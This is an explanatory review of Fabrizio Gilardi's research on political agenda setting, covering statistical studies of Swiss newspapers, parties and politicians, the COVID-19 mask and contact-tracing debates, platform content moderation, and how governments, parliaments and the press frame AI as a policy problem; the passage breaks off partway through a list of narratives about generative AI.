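# Fabrizio Gilardi's research on agenda setting and public attention to digital technology and AI

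## Gilardi's research questions and the rival views of who sets the political agenda

Fabrizio Gilardi is a political scientist who studies how issues gain political attention and how digital technology becomes a political problem. He is Professor of Policy Analysis at the University of Zurich and co-founder and director of the Digital Democracy Lab, according to *Fabrizio Gilardi* (2023), a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. His other subjects include gender and politics, and policy diffusion, or how one government's choices influence another's. From 2021 to 2025 he led PRODIGI ("Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy"), with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research.

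Much of this work is about who decides which issues politicians pay attention to, a question that communication researchers and political scientists have argued over since the 1970s. The rest is about what happens when people agree that an issue matters but disagree about what is wrong.

The political agenda is the list of issues that political actors pay attention to at a given time. The definition goes back to the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 counted only subjects that officials and the people close to them were paying "some serious attention" to. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to Switzerland, where climate change and gender equality rose high on the agenda before the national elections of October 2019, while immigration and relations with the European Union stayed in the background.

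Agenda setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, attract political attention. If newspapers run a week of stories about a polluted river and members of parliament then start asking about water quality, the newspapers have set the agenda. Parliament has set it if the stories followed the questions.

Salience is how much attention an issue gets. Researchers who work with texts measure it as the share of texts about the issue, so if 40 of the 1,000 articles in a day's newspapers concern immigration, its salience that day is 4 per cent. Salience among voters is the weight they give an issue, which researchers typically measure in the United States with a Gallup survey question about the "most important problem".

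Problem definition, which Gilardi also calls issue definition, is the contest over what is wrong, who is responsible and which policy would address it. His example on the project page *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy (PRODIGI)* is digital technology. Some people see it as a threat to democracy and want stricter regulation, while others expect it to widen participation and argue that tighter rules stifle innovation. Both groups may pay the same amount of attention to the issue.

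### News media, parties and social media as agenda setters

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "who determines what politics is about runs the country". The news media are the best-known candidate for that role. In 1972 the communication researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that when the mass media emphasise a topic, their audience comes to consider it important. Researchers in many countries have since found that media and public priorities are correlated.

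That claim concerns the public. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, extend it to politicians. They argue that politicians take coverage as a sign of what voters care about, and react to it whether or not it has influenced any voters. They cite a 1983 experiment in which policy makers, after watching television news, considered the topic more important and government action on it more urgent.

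Outside the laboratory, media influence is hard to tell from coincidence, because editors pick stories they expect their audience to want. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, addressed this problem by randomising when articles were published. Over nearly five years, they recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on one subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publication. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks.

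Across 35 such trials between October 2014 and March 2016, publication raised the number of posts by 19.4 per cent on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. The total came to 13,166 extra posts, which is 62.7 per cent of an average day's volume or 10.4 per cent of a week's. The increase came partly from more people taking part. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles conveyed. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

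This is strong causal evidence that even small outlets can change what people talk about, but it does not show that they can change the political agenda. King and colleagues counted posts by Twitter users in general, mostly in quiet news weeks, and did not test whether politicians then took up the same subjects.

The evidence on whether the media influence politicians' agendas is mixed. Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of periods outside election campaigns. Almost half reported a strong media effect on the political agenda and four a considerable one, while three reported a weak effect and four hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from what the researchers measured. Those who found strong effects had looked at symbolic agendas, such as a president's speeches and press releases, which need not affect policy, and effects were much weaker in studies of legislation or spending.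 This is unsurprising, because press offices exist partly to comment on the day's news, while budgets change slowly and require votes. *Introduction. Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts more than thirty further studies published between 2005 and 2015, covering more countries and with richer data.

During election campaigns, the evidence more consistently suggests that parties set the media's agenda. Heinz Brandenburg, whose work Walgrave and Van Aelst discuss, compared party and media agendas day by day in the British campaign of 1997. The parties' daily communications influenced what the media covered, and the parties hardly responded to the media. He found the same pattern in Ireland in 2002. In the 1990 race for governor of Texas, the candidates' television advertisements strongly affected television news, but the news did not affect the advertisements. However, Pippa Norris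 and colleagues, using the same British data as Brandenburg, had concluded that neither side set the other's agenda, so the answer may depend on the length of the time intervals compared.

Walgrave and Van Aelst find it startling that the media have so little influence on the political agenda during campaigns, since campaign talk is almost entirely symbolic and the media otherwise have the most influence over symbolic agendas. They attribute this to how parties and news organisations behave before a vote. Parties hold daily briefings, stage events and send newsrooms large numbers of press releases; in Australia, parties generated almost 85 per cent of campaign stories. News organisations give politics more space, and balance rules, which some broadcasters enforce with a stopwatch, leave editors less freedom to pursue their own issues. Editors can still favour one party's issues over another's.

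Most of this research predates social media. Politicians, like anyone else, can now post statements without going through an editor. Andrew Chadwick, a scholar of political communication, coined the term "hybrid media system" for the resulting environment, in which newspapers, broadcasters, online outlets and social-media users constantly react to one another. He argues that power in such a system belongs to those who can "create, tap, or steer information flows" to suit their goals.

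Jungherr, Posegga and An (2019), in *Discursive Power in Contemporary Media Systems*, agree that editors have lost much of their power as gatekeepers. Publishing has become cheap, competition for attention is fierce, and a story that one newsroom ignores will find an audience elsewhere. Newsrooms also adjust their coverage to what people click on and share. But Jungherr and his co-authors find Chadwick's definition too vague to measure, so they propose "discursive power", the ability to introduce, amplify and maintain topics, frames and speakers in political debate. A researcher can observe it whenever one contributor picks up something from another.

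Jungherr and colleagues give the example of a blog that breaks a story, which spreads widely only after a leading newspaper picks it up. Without that detail, the case would look like a victory of new media over old. They acknowledge that other scholars, including Matthew Hindman and Ralph Schroeder, stress the continuing influence of established news organisations.

Separate studies suggest that influence runs in several directions. Gilardi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux in which journalists rated tweets as no less newsworthy than Associated Press headlines, and a study that found the *New York Times* responsive to what members of Congress posted. They also cite research on election campaigns in which traditional media remained gatekeepers. More people can now try to set the agenda, but they do not necessarily succeed.

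Twitter also gave researchers something that they had lacked, a daily record of what politicians, citizens and journalists were talking about, all in the same format. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used it to ask whether American legislators lead public discussion or follow it. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of Congress from 2013 and 2014, together with those of the 36 largest media outlets and of four samples of users:

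- about 25,000 randomly chosen Americans;
- 10,000 people who followed at least one of five national news outlets;
- 10,000 Republican supporters, who followed at least three Republican members of Congress and no Democrats;
- 10,000 Democratic supporters, chosen in the same way.

A topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, sorted the legislators' tweets into 100 topics. The researchers kept the political ones and merged near-duplicates, which left 46 issues, from gun violence to student debt. They then calculated the daily share of attention that each group gave to each issue.

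They then fitted a vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model that predicts each of several time series from its own past values and those of the others. Because most daily shares are close to zero, they modelled log(Y/(1 − Y)) instead of the share Y itself, and they used the previous seven days of every group's attention as predictors. They used the fitted model to estimate the total extra attention the other groups would give an issue over 15 days if one group raised its attention to that issue by ten percentage points for a single day.

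After such a rise among Republican supporters, both parties in Congress added about 3 points of attention in total. When legislators increased their attention first, Republican supporters added only 1.25 points in response to Republicans and 0.75 in response to Democrats. The authors therefore conclude that legislators are more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it.

Legislators mostly follow their own party's supporters. A rise in attention to an issue among randomly chosen users raised attention to it by about 2 points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans, a smaller effect than that of any other group of citizens. Over the two years, the issues that Republican legislators discussed correlated at 0.77 with those of Republican supporters and at 0.34 with those of the randomly chosen users.

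Barberá and colleagues add two cautions. First, legislators talk about politics far more than citizens do, so a ten-point jump is much likelier to start in Congress than among the public, and even a weaker response to each jump may add up to considerable influence. Second, a VAR shows which group tends to move first, but not whether it causes the other to move. Something outside the model could prompt supporters to tweet in the morning and their representatives to tweet in the afternoon. They also found that shifts in media attention predicted later shifts among politicians and citizens more strongly than the reverse.

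Gilardi and colleagues applied this method to Switzerland, studying newspapers, parties and politicians instead of samples of citizens. They found that, overall, none of the three agendas led the others more than it followed them.

### From attention to problem definition

Measures of salience show that people are discussing an issue, but not what they think the problem is. In his Berlin talk *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy*, Gilardi (2019) started from the view of the political scientists Charles Elder and Roger Cobb that policy problems "are not a priori givens but rather are matters of definition". His example was a study with Charles Shipan and Bruno Wüest of how 49 American newspapers framed smoking bans between 1996 and 2013. They sorted the relevant passages from 560,000 articles into topics such as health, personal freedom and effects on casinos. The same law can lead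 to different debates depending on whether people see it as protecting bar staff from lung disease or as telling adults how to live.

Gilardi applied the argument to technology in *Digital Technology, Politics, and Policy-Making*, a short 2022 book. He argues that many people agree digital technology causes problems but disagree about what the problems are, so the contest to define them shapes regulation. CORDIS's *Identifying threats and opportunities in the digital democracy*, the European Commission's description of PRODIGI, mentions the manipulation of public opinion, interference in elections and the surveillance state. Someone worried about manipulation will want rules for the platforms, while someone worried about surveillance will want limits on what the state may collect, and may distrust a law that gives officials more say over online speech.

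Gilardi started PRODIGI because, in his view, scholars of digital politics had paid little explicit attention to problem definition, and scholars of problem definition had left out digital technology. The project aimed to develop a theory of problem definition that takes account of digital technology, develop computational methods for measuring problem definition, analyse how it works in policy responses to technology's effects on democracy, and test in survey experiments whether different definitions change people's opinions.

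*Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy*, the Commission's list of the project's publications on CORDIS, has 29 entries, which serve these aims unevenly. About a third concern the related subjects of misinformation, false news or trust in the media. The work on methods is the most clearly complete. In 2023 Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled texts better than crowd workers, who are paid online for small tasks. The team followed this with a practical guide to labelling texts with open-source models. These tools are useful for measuring problem definition and for much else. The 2022 book is the main contribution to theory. There are also experiments, most directly in Gilardi's work with Emma Hoes on whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw concern away from present harms.

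PRODIGI's published work includes only part of the planned analysis of actual politics. The project's researchers published studies of the Twitter debate over Donald Trump's ban from the platform and of how negative press coverage affects the way platforms govern themselves. Gilardi also intended to compare the United States and Germany, using social media posts, news, press releases, parliamentary debates and party manifestos, to find out which definitions spread from political actors to the political agenda. Judging by the titles, nothing on the Commission's list makes that comparison. It was the part of PRODIGI designed to trace how a definition gains support in politics, and without it the book's claim that contests over definitions shape regulation is supported more by argument than by measurement.

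## Two Swiss studies of who leads and who follows

Gilardi's closest measurements of political attention come from two studies of Switzerland that he wrote with Theresa Gessler, Maël Kubli and Stefan Müller. One covers newspapers, parties and politicians in 2018 and 2019. The other covers the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020 and adds a group of Twitter users who follow the news closely.

### The data and the hypotheses

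For *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, Gilardi and colleagues collected 2.78 million articles from 84 newspapers, about 6,500 tweets from the official accounts of the main parties, and about 210,000 tweets from those parties' politicians. They counted every candidate in the October 2019 national election as a politician, so some of the 1,101 accounts belonged to people who held no office.

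They tracked the environment, gender equality, immigration and relations with the European Union. In 2019, the climate strikes pushed the environment up the agenda, and the national women's strike of 14 June, the largest protest in Switzerland for decades, did the same for gender equality. Relations with the EU drew attention mainly before a May 2019 referendum on gun rules, which affected the country's agreements with the bloc.

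The authors had three hypotheses:

- Parties lead newspapers, because most research on election campaigns had found this.
- Newspapers lead politicians, because politicians want coverage and are likelier to get it by talking about what is already in the news.
- Parties lead politicians, because a single candidate seldom has the prominence to move a whole party in a country that spreads power as widely as Switzerland does.

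They acknowledged an argument against the first hypothesis. Tweets are a symbolic agenda, like parliamentary questions, and the media usually have most influence on symbolic agendas.

### How the authors classified the texts

Three million texts were too many to read, so the researchers trained software to label them. For newspapers, a filter based on keywords and names first removed the articles unrelated to Swiss politics, about 80 per cent of the total. To label the rest, the researchers trained a classifier on articles that the chronicle *Année Politique Suisse* had already sorted by hand. The German training examples ranged from 1,210 articles on gender to 9,889 on the environment.

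A classifier trained on newspapers worked badly on tweets, so the researchers trained another on tweets with hashtags that clearly belonged to one issue, using each hashtag to label the tweet's issue. Both classifiers combined three statistical models. Each model estimated how likely a text was to belong to each topic, and the classifier assigned the text to the topic with the highest total.

The authors checked the labels with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of texts labelled "environment" that really are about the environment, and recall is the share of all environment texts that the classifier finds. The formula is:

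F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Texts | F1, German | F1, French |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 78% | 86% |
| Tweets | 88% | 65% |

Precision was only 46 per cent for French tweets about the environment, so more than half of the tweets with that label were about something else. Random errors of this kind usually hide a relationship rather than create one, so they probably do not explain the study's most striking result, which concerns the environment.

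### The model

The study uses the same kind of vector autoregression (VAR) as Barberá and colleagues used for the American Congress. The authors convert each daily share of attention, Y, into log odds, as in the American study:

Z = log(Y / (1 − Y))

This spreads out the small values. A share of 1 per cent becomes −4.6, 10 per cent becomes −2.2 and 50 per cent becomes 0. The model then predicts each group's attention from the past week:

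Z(i, j, t) = α(j) + Σ β(i, k, p) × Z(k, j, t − p) + ε(i, j, t)

Here i is the group whose attention the model predicts, j is the issue and t is the day. The sum runs over every group k, including i itself, and every lag p from one to seven days. Each β measures how much group k's attention p days ago helps predict group i's attention today. The term α(j) accounts for some issues always getting more attention than others, and ε is the part of group i's attention that the model does not predict.

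The model also includes press releases, and tweets by newspapers, government offices and other organisations. Without them, a link between party tweets and newspaper articles might only reflect a press release from the same day.

An equation with this many coefficients is hard to interpret directly, so the authors simulated the same one-day jump in each group's attention, from 0 to 10 per cent, and measured how the other groups responded over the following week. They subtracted the response in one direction from the response in the other to find out whether one group leads another more than it follows, and used 1,000 simulations to estimate the uncertainty.

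### Mostly balanced influence, with one exception

Attention mostly moved in both directions. When politicians tweeted more about the environment, newspapers then published more about it, and politicians responded about as strongly when newspapers published more. The largest responses followed party tweets, while responses to newspapers were small. On other issues, parties seemed to lead politicians slightly, as the authors had expected, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

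The exception was the environment, where newspapers responded to parties by about two percentage points more than parties responded to newspapers. This surprised the authors, who had expected that parties couldn't draw more attention to an issue that was already so prominent. They suggest that the climate strikes made what parties said about the environment resonate more with the public.

One reason for caution is the number of comparisons. Three pairs of groups and four issues make 12, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the comparisons were independent and no group really led another, the chance of finding at least one apparent leader would still be 46 per cent.

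The same team also did not find the exception in a related analysis. *Issue Ownership and Agenda Setting in the 2019 Swiss National Elections* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) used data from January to October 2019, combined each party's tweets with its press releases and modelled the parties separately. Newspaper attention to the environment was unrelated to how much the parties emphasised it. Newspapers did respond to parties on gender, the issue with the least attention overall. A ten-point rise in the Greens' attention to gender preceded a rise of about 2.8 points in the newspapers' attention to it. In the study of 2018 and 2019, the response on gender was not statistically significant.

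The two analyses are not directly comparable. A single party publishes only a few texts a day, so the election analysis could have missed a real effect. But the data overlap heavily, and a robust result should not move from one issue to another when the researchers change the period and the grouping. Gilardi and colleagues conclude that neither parties nor newspapers were responsible for most of the attention to the environment in 2019.

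### How many articles is three percentage points?

After a ten-point rise in party tweets about the environment, newspapers' attention to the environment rose by about three percentage points over the following week. In the published article, Gilardi and colleagues equate this increase with about 800 newspaper articles, and a one-point rise in newspapers' attention to gender with about 260.

Spread over 104 weeks, 2.78 million articles is about 26,700 a week, and 3 per cent of that is about 800. That figure would be right if the environment's share of coverage were three points above normal every day of the week.

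However, the paper's description of its method implies that the three points are a sum of daily changes. The paper reports cumulative responses, which add up the extra attention on each day. If the environment's share of coverage rises by 1.5 points on the first day, 1 point on the second and 0.5 on the third, and then returns to normal, the cumulative response is three points. Newspapers publish about 3,800 articles a day, so the extra coverage is 57 articles, then 38, then 19, or about 115 in all, which is one seventh of 800.

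The appendix supports this reading, since the cumulative response hardly changes after the third day. If coverage had stayed three points above normal all week, the cumulative response would have kept climbing, to 21 points by the seventh day.

The smaller number, 115 extra articles, is also more believable. Swiss newspapers published about 400 articles a week on the environment in 2019, and almost 800 in the busiest weeks. An extra 800 would have tripled the usual coverage, while an extra 115 would have raised it by a little more than a quarter.

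Even 115 articles is a lot to follow such a small rise in party tweeting. The parties together posted about nine tweets a day, so a ten-point rise in their attention is roughly one extra tweet. The same rise is about 29 tweets for politicians and about 380 articles for newspapers. Some of the 115 articles may be the same story printed in sister papers, such as the regional editions of the *Luzerner Zeitung*. But it is hard to believe that a single party tweet causes 115 articles. More likely, parties tweet about the environment on days when something has happened that newspapers are about to cover anyway.

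### Prediction and cause

The model would show parties leading newspapers if both reacted to the same event but parties reacted faster. The climate strikes are the obvious candidate for such an event. A party can tweet during a march, but a printed newspaper cannot report it until the next morning.

Gilardi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly cover the organisations behind the strikes. They nevertheless write that the differences they found "can be attributed specifically to the social media activity of parties", because the model includes press releases. That does not follow, since press releases account for what parties said elsewhere but not for events outside the parties. Adding the strike dates to the model would have been a better check. An experiment that randomised the timing of messages, as Gary King and his co-authors did with American news outlets, would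 have been better still.

It is also unclear how much of this reached voters. During the 2019 campaign, about 15 per cent of respondents in the Swiss election survey said they paid attention to political news on social media, compared with over 50 per cent for newspapers. The authors argue that tweets reach a wider audience because journalists read and quote them. This is plausible, but it means most voters would hear of a tweet through newspapers. The argument also depends on journalists' habits at the time, and all the data predate Twitter's change to X in 2023.

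### COVID-19: the problem and the solutions

Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media and Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Switzerland*, applied the same model to the period from 25 February 2020, the day of the first confirmed Swiss case, to 12 August. They limited the study to texts in German, which came from four main groups:

- 76 newspapers, with 441,458 articles;
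- 69 party accounts, with 2,220 tweets;
- 696 politicians, with 68,023 tweets;
- 19,487 members of the "attentive public", with 517,264 tweets.

The attentive public consisted of Twitter users who followed at least five Swiss news outlets. Few people follow that many, and some of those who do are probably journalists or party activists, so the group is a poor proxy for the average voter.

The study's main innovation was to separate attention to a problem, COVID-19, from attention to its possible solutions, which were rules on face masks and the SwissCovid app that helped to trace the contacts of infected people. The authors expected groups to influence one another more over the solutions, because a pandemic gets everybody's attention without prompting, but people can ignore a proposal about masks until somebody makes an issue of it. Rens Vliegenthart and Alyt Damstra had earlier found a similar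 pattern in the economic crisis of 2007 and 2008, when the media had less influence on the political agenda in the countries that the crisis hit hardest.

The results largely supported this. Well over half of all newspaper articles mentioned COVID-19 at the peak in March, and the share stayed above 20 per cent for the rest of the period. Yet a rise in one group's attention to COVID-19 seldom predicted a rise in another's. The main exception was that politicians tweeted more about the pandemic after the attentive public did.

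In the debate over masks, by contrast, the attentive public and individual politicians led, while parties and newspapers followed. When the attentive public tweeted more about masks, politicians and newspapers then gave the topic more attention. Newspapers also led the attentive public, but less strongly. Politicians' tweets about masks predicted later attention from parties and newspapers.

Parties had a different role in 2018 and 2019, when their tweets were followed by the largest responses. One possible reason for the change is that parties plan their messages for an election campaign, but nobody had planned for a pandemic. Another is that the government made decisions without parliament for several weeks in the spring, which left ordinary politicians with few places other than social media to press their views.

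The study usefully distinguishes the problem from its solutions but does not separate them completely. The authors counted every text about masks or the app as a text about COVID-19 too, so their measure of attention to the problem includes attention to the solutions. Without this overlap, the results for COVID-19 and for masks would probably differ more.

Gilardi and his co-authors draw two broader conclusions from the mask debate, and both go further than the data. The first is that politicians and the attentive public seem to have prepared the ground for the rule of 6 July that made masks compulsory on public transport. Politicians had been tweeting about masks for a long time, but the study did not test what influenced the government's decision, and rising infections could have prompted both the tweets and the rule.

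The other conclusion is that social media make it harder for party and media elites to build a consensus on crisis measures. The study counted how often people mentioned masks, without separating tweets in favour from tweets against. It therefore provides evidence that parties and newspapers did not control when people talked about masks, but no evidence about whether they could influence people's opinions of masks.

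### The contact-tracing app

The SwissCovid app is the only digital technology in either study, and it received much less attention than masks. Attention to it on social media did not rise after newspaper coverage or after tweets by the attentive public. Newspapers responded slightly to parties. The clearest link was that politicians led the attentive public, the opposite of the pattern for masks, but the effect was well below one percentage point.

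The authors suggest that masks became a broad public argument because the government made them compulsory in certain places, while the app remained voluntary. Discussion of the app stayed mostly among people interested in its technical design or in privacy. Some people feared that the state would use it for surveillance.

These results are less reliable than those for masks. The authors searched for texts about the app with keywords that included the bare word "app". In a check of 100 tweets from this search, 12 were about something else, often apps for video calls or online teaching, compared with 3 in 100 for masks. Newspapers also frequently mentioned their own apps, and the authors could not remove all of these mentions. This much irrelevant material in the newspaper data could easily have hidden a real link between coverage of the app and tweets about it.

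As with masks, the study measured only how much attention the app received, not how people defined the problem. The list of frequent words in these tweets includes the German for "voluntarily", which hints at what people were arguing about, but the study did not analyse the arguments.

Neither study measured attention to AI. The newspaper classifier for 2018 and 2019 had 18 categories, from agriculture to the labour market, and none was for digital technology. Adding one would have required hundreds or thousands of hand-labelled examples. Language models such as ChatGPT, which Gilardi's team tested for this purpose in 2023, have since made this much easier, because a researcher can describe a new category in a few sentences instead of collecting examples.

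## How the press and politicians have treated digital technology and AI as problems

The Swiss studies counted how often people mentioned an issue. Research on social media platforms and AI has also looked at tone, opinions for and against, and the policy fields people connect with a technology. This work includes two competing views of how technology becomes a political problem.

One view is that news coverage and public controversy push companies and governments to act. For example, a newspaper exposes a misuse of data, users and advertisers get angry, and the company rewrites its rules. The other view is that governments and industry define the problem themselves, mostly as a question of innovation, meaning how to develop the technology quickly and profit from it. They can do this because they know the most about a new technology and because officials consult firms when drafting policy.

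### Public pressure on platforms

Platforms have always removed posts and banned users, but this content moderation became a major political issue when many of them banned Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Content Moderation As a Political Issue*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 9 million tweets and retweets about content moderation, posted by over 3 million users between January 2020 and April 2021.

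Left-leaning users made content moderation a prominent issue. This is a little surprising, since Trump's supporters had the most obvious reason to complain. Across the political spectrum, the most important topic was Section 230, a US law that protects websites from legal responsibility for what their users post and leaves them free to remove posts that break their rules. Opinions of the law were fairly volatile and became more polarised over the period.

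In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli sorted tweets about Section 230 into positive, negative and neutral. These labels do not show what people think the problem is. One person may oppose the law because platforms remove too much content and another because they remove too little, but their tweets would get the same label.

Alizadeh and colleagues describe the debate but do not test whether it changed anything. Nahema Marchal, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2025) came closer by asking whether bad press predicts changes in platforms' rules. The team included several PRODIGI researchers, but Gilardi was not an author.

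The researchers collected articles published between 2005 and the start of 2021 by 26 leading American and British outlets, and kept the 19,560 with Facebook, Twitter or YouTube in the headline. Software trained on hand-labelled sentences classified 34 per cent of these articles as critical of the platform. Facebook received most of the criticism, which increased after 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data. The researchers also used an archive of platform policies to identify 252 changes to terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, of which 126 were Facebook's, 90 Twitter's and 36 YouTube's.

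To connect the articles with the changes, the researchers used survival analysis, a method common in medicine for studying how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, the rate at which an event happens at a given moment if it has not happened yet. Here the event is a change of rules, and the clock restarts after each one. In simplified form, the model is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

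In this equation, t is the time since the platform's last change, h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, and each x is a possible influence, such as the amount of negative coverage since that change. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor that multiplies the hazard when x rises by one unit. The researchers used coverage up to the previous week because companies need time to respond.

| Influence since the platform's last change | Hazard ratio |
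|---|---|
| Negative coverage of the platform | 1.06 |
| Other coverage of the platform | 0.97 |
| Total news coverage | 0.98 |
| Coverage of regulatory action against the platform | 0.87 |
| A competitor changed its rules | 0.68 |

Each extra unit of negative coverage was associated with a 6 per cent higher hazard of a platform changing its rules. If a platform had a 10 per cent chance of changing its rules in a given week, one more unit would raise that chance to about 10.6 per cent, and ten more would raise it to about 17 per cent, because the hazard ratios multiply. The association was strongest in the first three months after a change and lasted until about the 32nd week.

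This supports the first view, but other results fit it less well. If platforms gave way to pressure, news of regulatory action should also have been followed by more changes, but it was followed by fewer. Companies may wait to see what a regulator will demand before they change anything. The result could also be a statistical artifact, because all the coverage counts restart after a change and then grow together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

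Criticism of a platform's policies and strategy predicted changes no better than criticism in general. Marchal and her co-authors infer that companies respond to threats to their legitimacy, whatever the criticism is about. But an election or a scandal could also prompt both critical articles and new rules. The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that new rules attract bad press, by showing that changes did not predict more negative coverage over the following four weeks. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause.

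The study also did not examine what the changes were, so a rule that weakened users' privacy counts the same as one that strengthened it. Some concessions are also brief. In October 2020, after a year of pressure over political advertising, Facebook announced it would stop running political ads once the polls closed in the US election, and it lifted the ban in March 2021. The study is good evidence that platforms revise their rules sooner when the press is hostile, but it cannot show that they fix what the press complained about.

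### AI as an innovation issue in Germany

The second view has more support in early research on AI. Bareis and Katzenbach cite studies from 2017 to 2019 that found business actors appeared in news about AI much more often than anyone else, and that coverage mainly showcased the latest products. They call this "industry agenda-setting" and argue that it directed attention to AI's potential and away from its limitations. If they are right, the press spread the industry's account of AI more than it challenged it.

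Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, studied the German debate around the government's first AI strategy, published in November 2018. They collected 356 speeches in the federal parliament, 2,865 articles from two national newspapers and 817 comments that firms, associations and others submitted to a government consultation on the strategy. The data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

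The researchers counted keywords in all these texts. They also read the speeches, the comments and 281 of the articles, and coded 6,421 statements by hand. For each statement, they recorded the speaker and the policy field linked to AI, such as technology, health or civil rights. They then drew networks linking each group to the fields it mentioned most.

Most groups treated AI mainly as a technology and innovation issue, and linked it to government operations, international cooperation and the economy. Civil rights, the field closest to present harms such as discrimination, received less attention overall. It was more prominent in parliament, where the Left party and the far-right AfD often raised it.

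Innovation did not crowd out everything else. The authors measured how widely attention was spread with Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

In this formula, p is each field's share of attention, and H is higher when the shares are more equal. H ranged from 2.31 in the consultation to 2.46 in parliament. Attention divided equally among 10 to 12 fields would give about the same values.

The best evidence that industry shaped the official definition comes from comparing the strategy with the three debates. The strategy's priorities correlated at 0.90 with those in the consultation, where firms, business groups and scientists were the most active participants. The correlation was 0.77 for newspapers and 0.51 for parliament. However, participants in the consultation were commenting on parts of the strategy, so their comments would have resembled it even if they had no influence.

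Lemke and her co-authors doubt that the government controlled the debate. In the newspapers, the health ministry talked about health, the transport ministry about transport and the justice ministry mostly about civil rights. Opposition parties used AI to promote the issues they were already known for, and only the two governing parties stayed close to the strategy. Firms, business groups and scientists agreed more with one another than the ministries did.

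The study is less informative about risk. Demands for more research money and for limits on research could both count as technology policy, so the prominence of that field does not prove that everyone welcomed AI. The coding scheme also had no category for existential risk, so a politician's warning about losing control of AI would have been counted under whichever policy field came up.

The German government could present AI as an economic opportunity in a national debate about innovation while supporting restrictions on it at the European level. Lemke and colleagues cite research by Ronit Justo-Hanani, which found that Germany and other governments successfully promoted risk-based AI rules there.

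### Parliaments and newspapers after ChatGPT

Politicians paid more attention to risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) used text-analysis software and close reading to compare speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after the release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation.

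These findings partly support both views. A company's product set off the surge, but politicians did not simply adopt the industry's view of it. Their priorities also differed. American legislators emphasised defence, while Singapore's linked AI to economic innovation and worker training. The European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance, and Swiss politicians said relatively little, mostly about regulation.

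Existential risk is not among these national priorities. The heading "Ethics and regulation" could cover a speech about biased hiring software or one about human extinction, so the surge is evidence of growing concern about AI but not about existential risk specifically.

A study of the European Parliament by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer seems to support the opposite conclusion. They examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT's release. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, describes a lasting belief that governments can control AI effectively if they coordinate their rules.

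The two findings are compatible, because politicians can talk about an issue much more often without changing what they say about it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the Parliament was already debating how to regulate AI when ChatGPT appeared. The Parliament's confidence that AI can be governed also seems hard to reconcile with the existential-risk narrative, which stresses the loss of human control.

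Newspaper coverage of AI also differs between countries. Jing Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,746 articles about AI from China, Germany and the United States, published between 2012 and 2024. ZeMKI's *New Publication about the Discursive Order of AI* (2026), a summary by a media research centre at the University of Bremen, reports that each country's coverage had a distinct profile, although some trends overlapped and coverage in one country took account of the others. These findings don't measure how much of the coverage was about risk.

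Related work by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) suggests where such differences come from. According to ZeMKI's *New Publication Explores Global AI Imaginaries*, people in many countries talk about an "AI race" but mean different things by it. American companies and other interested groups often describe a competition to innovate, the European Union emphasises regulation and digital sovereignty, and in China the state's vision dominates. This fits the second view, though governments do not all define AI as a matter of innovation.

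Direct measurements of risk coverage suggest that existential risk has been a minor theme. In a sample of news media from 27 countries, societal risks were the most common kind, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks.

Such rankings depend on how researchers draw the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers English-language outlets in six countries, combines environmental with socioeconomic risks, and the combined category ranks first. The paper also reports that in the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

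### Four narratives about generative AI

Gilardi took up these competing accounts of AI in a 2024 commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, written with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes. Its subject is generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary by Gohdes's university in Berlin, lists the four narratives that the authors distinguish:

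- The existential-risk narrative warns that future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
- The effective accelerationist narrative calls for rapid development, because AI could solve global problems and its risks are minimal.
- The immediate-risk narrative gives priority to present harms, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access to the technology.
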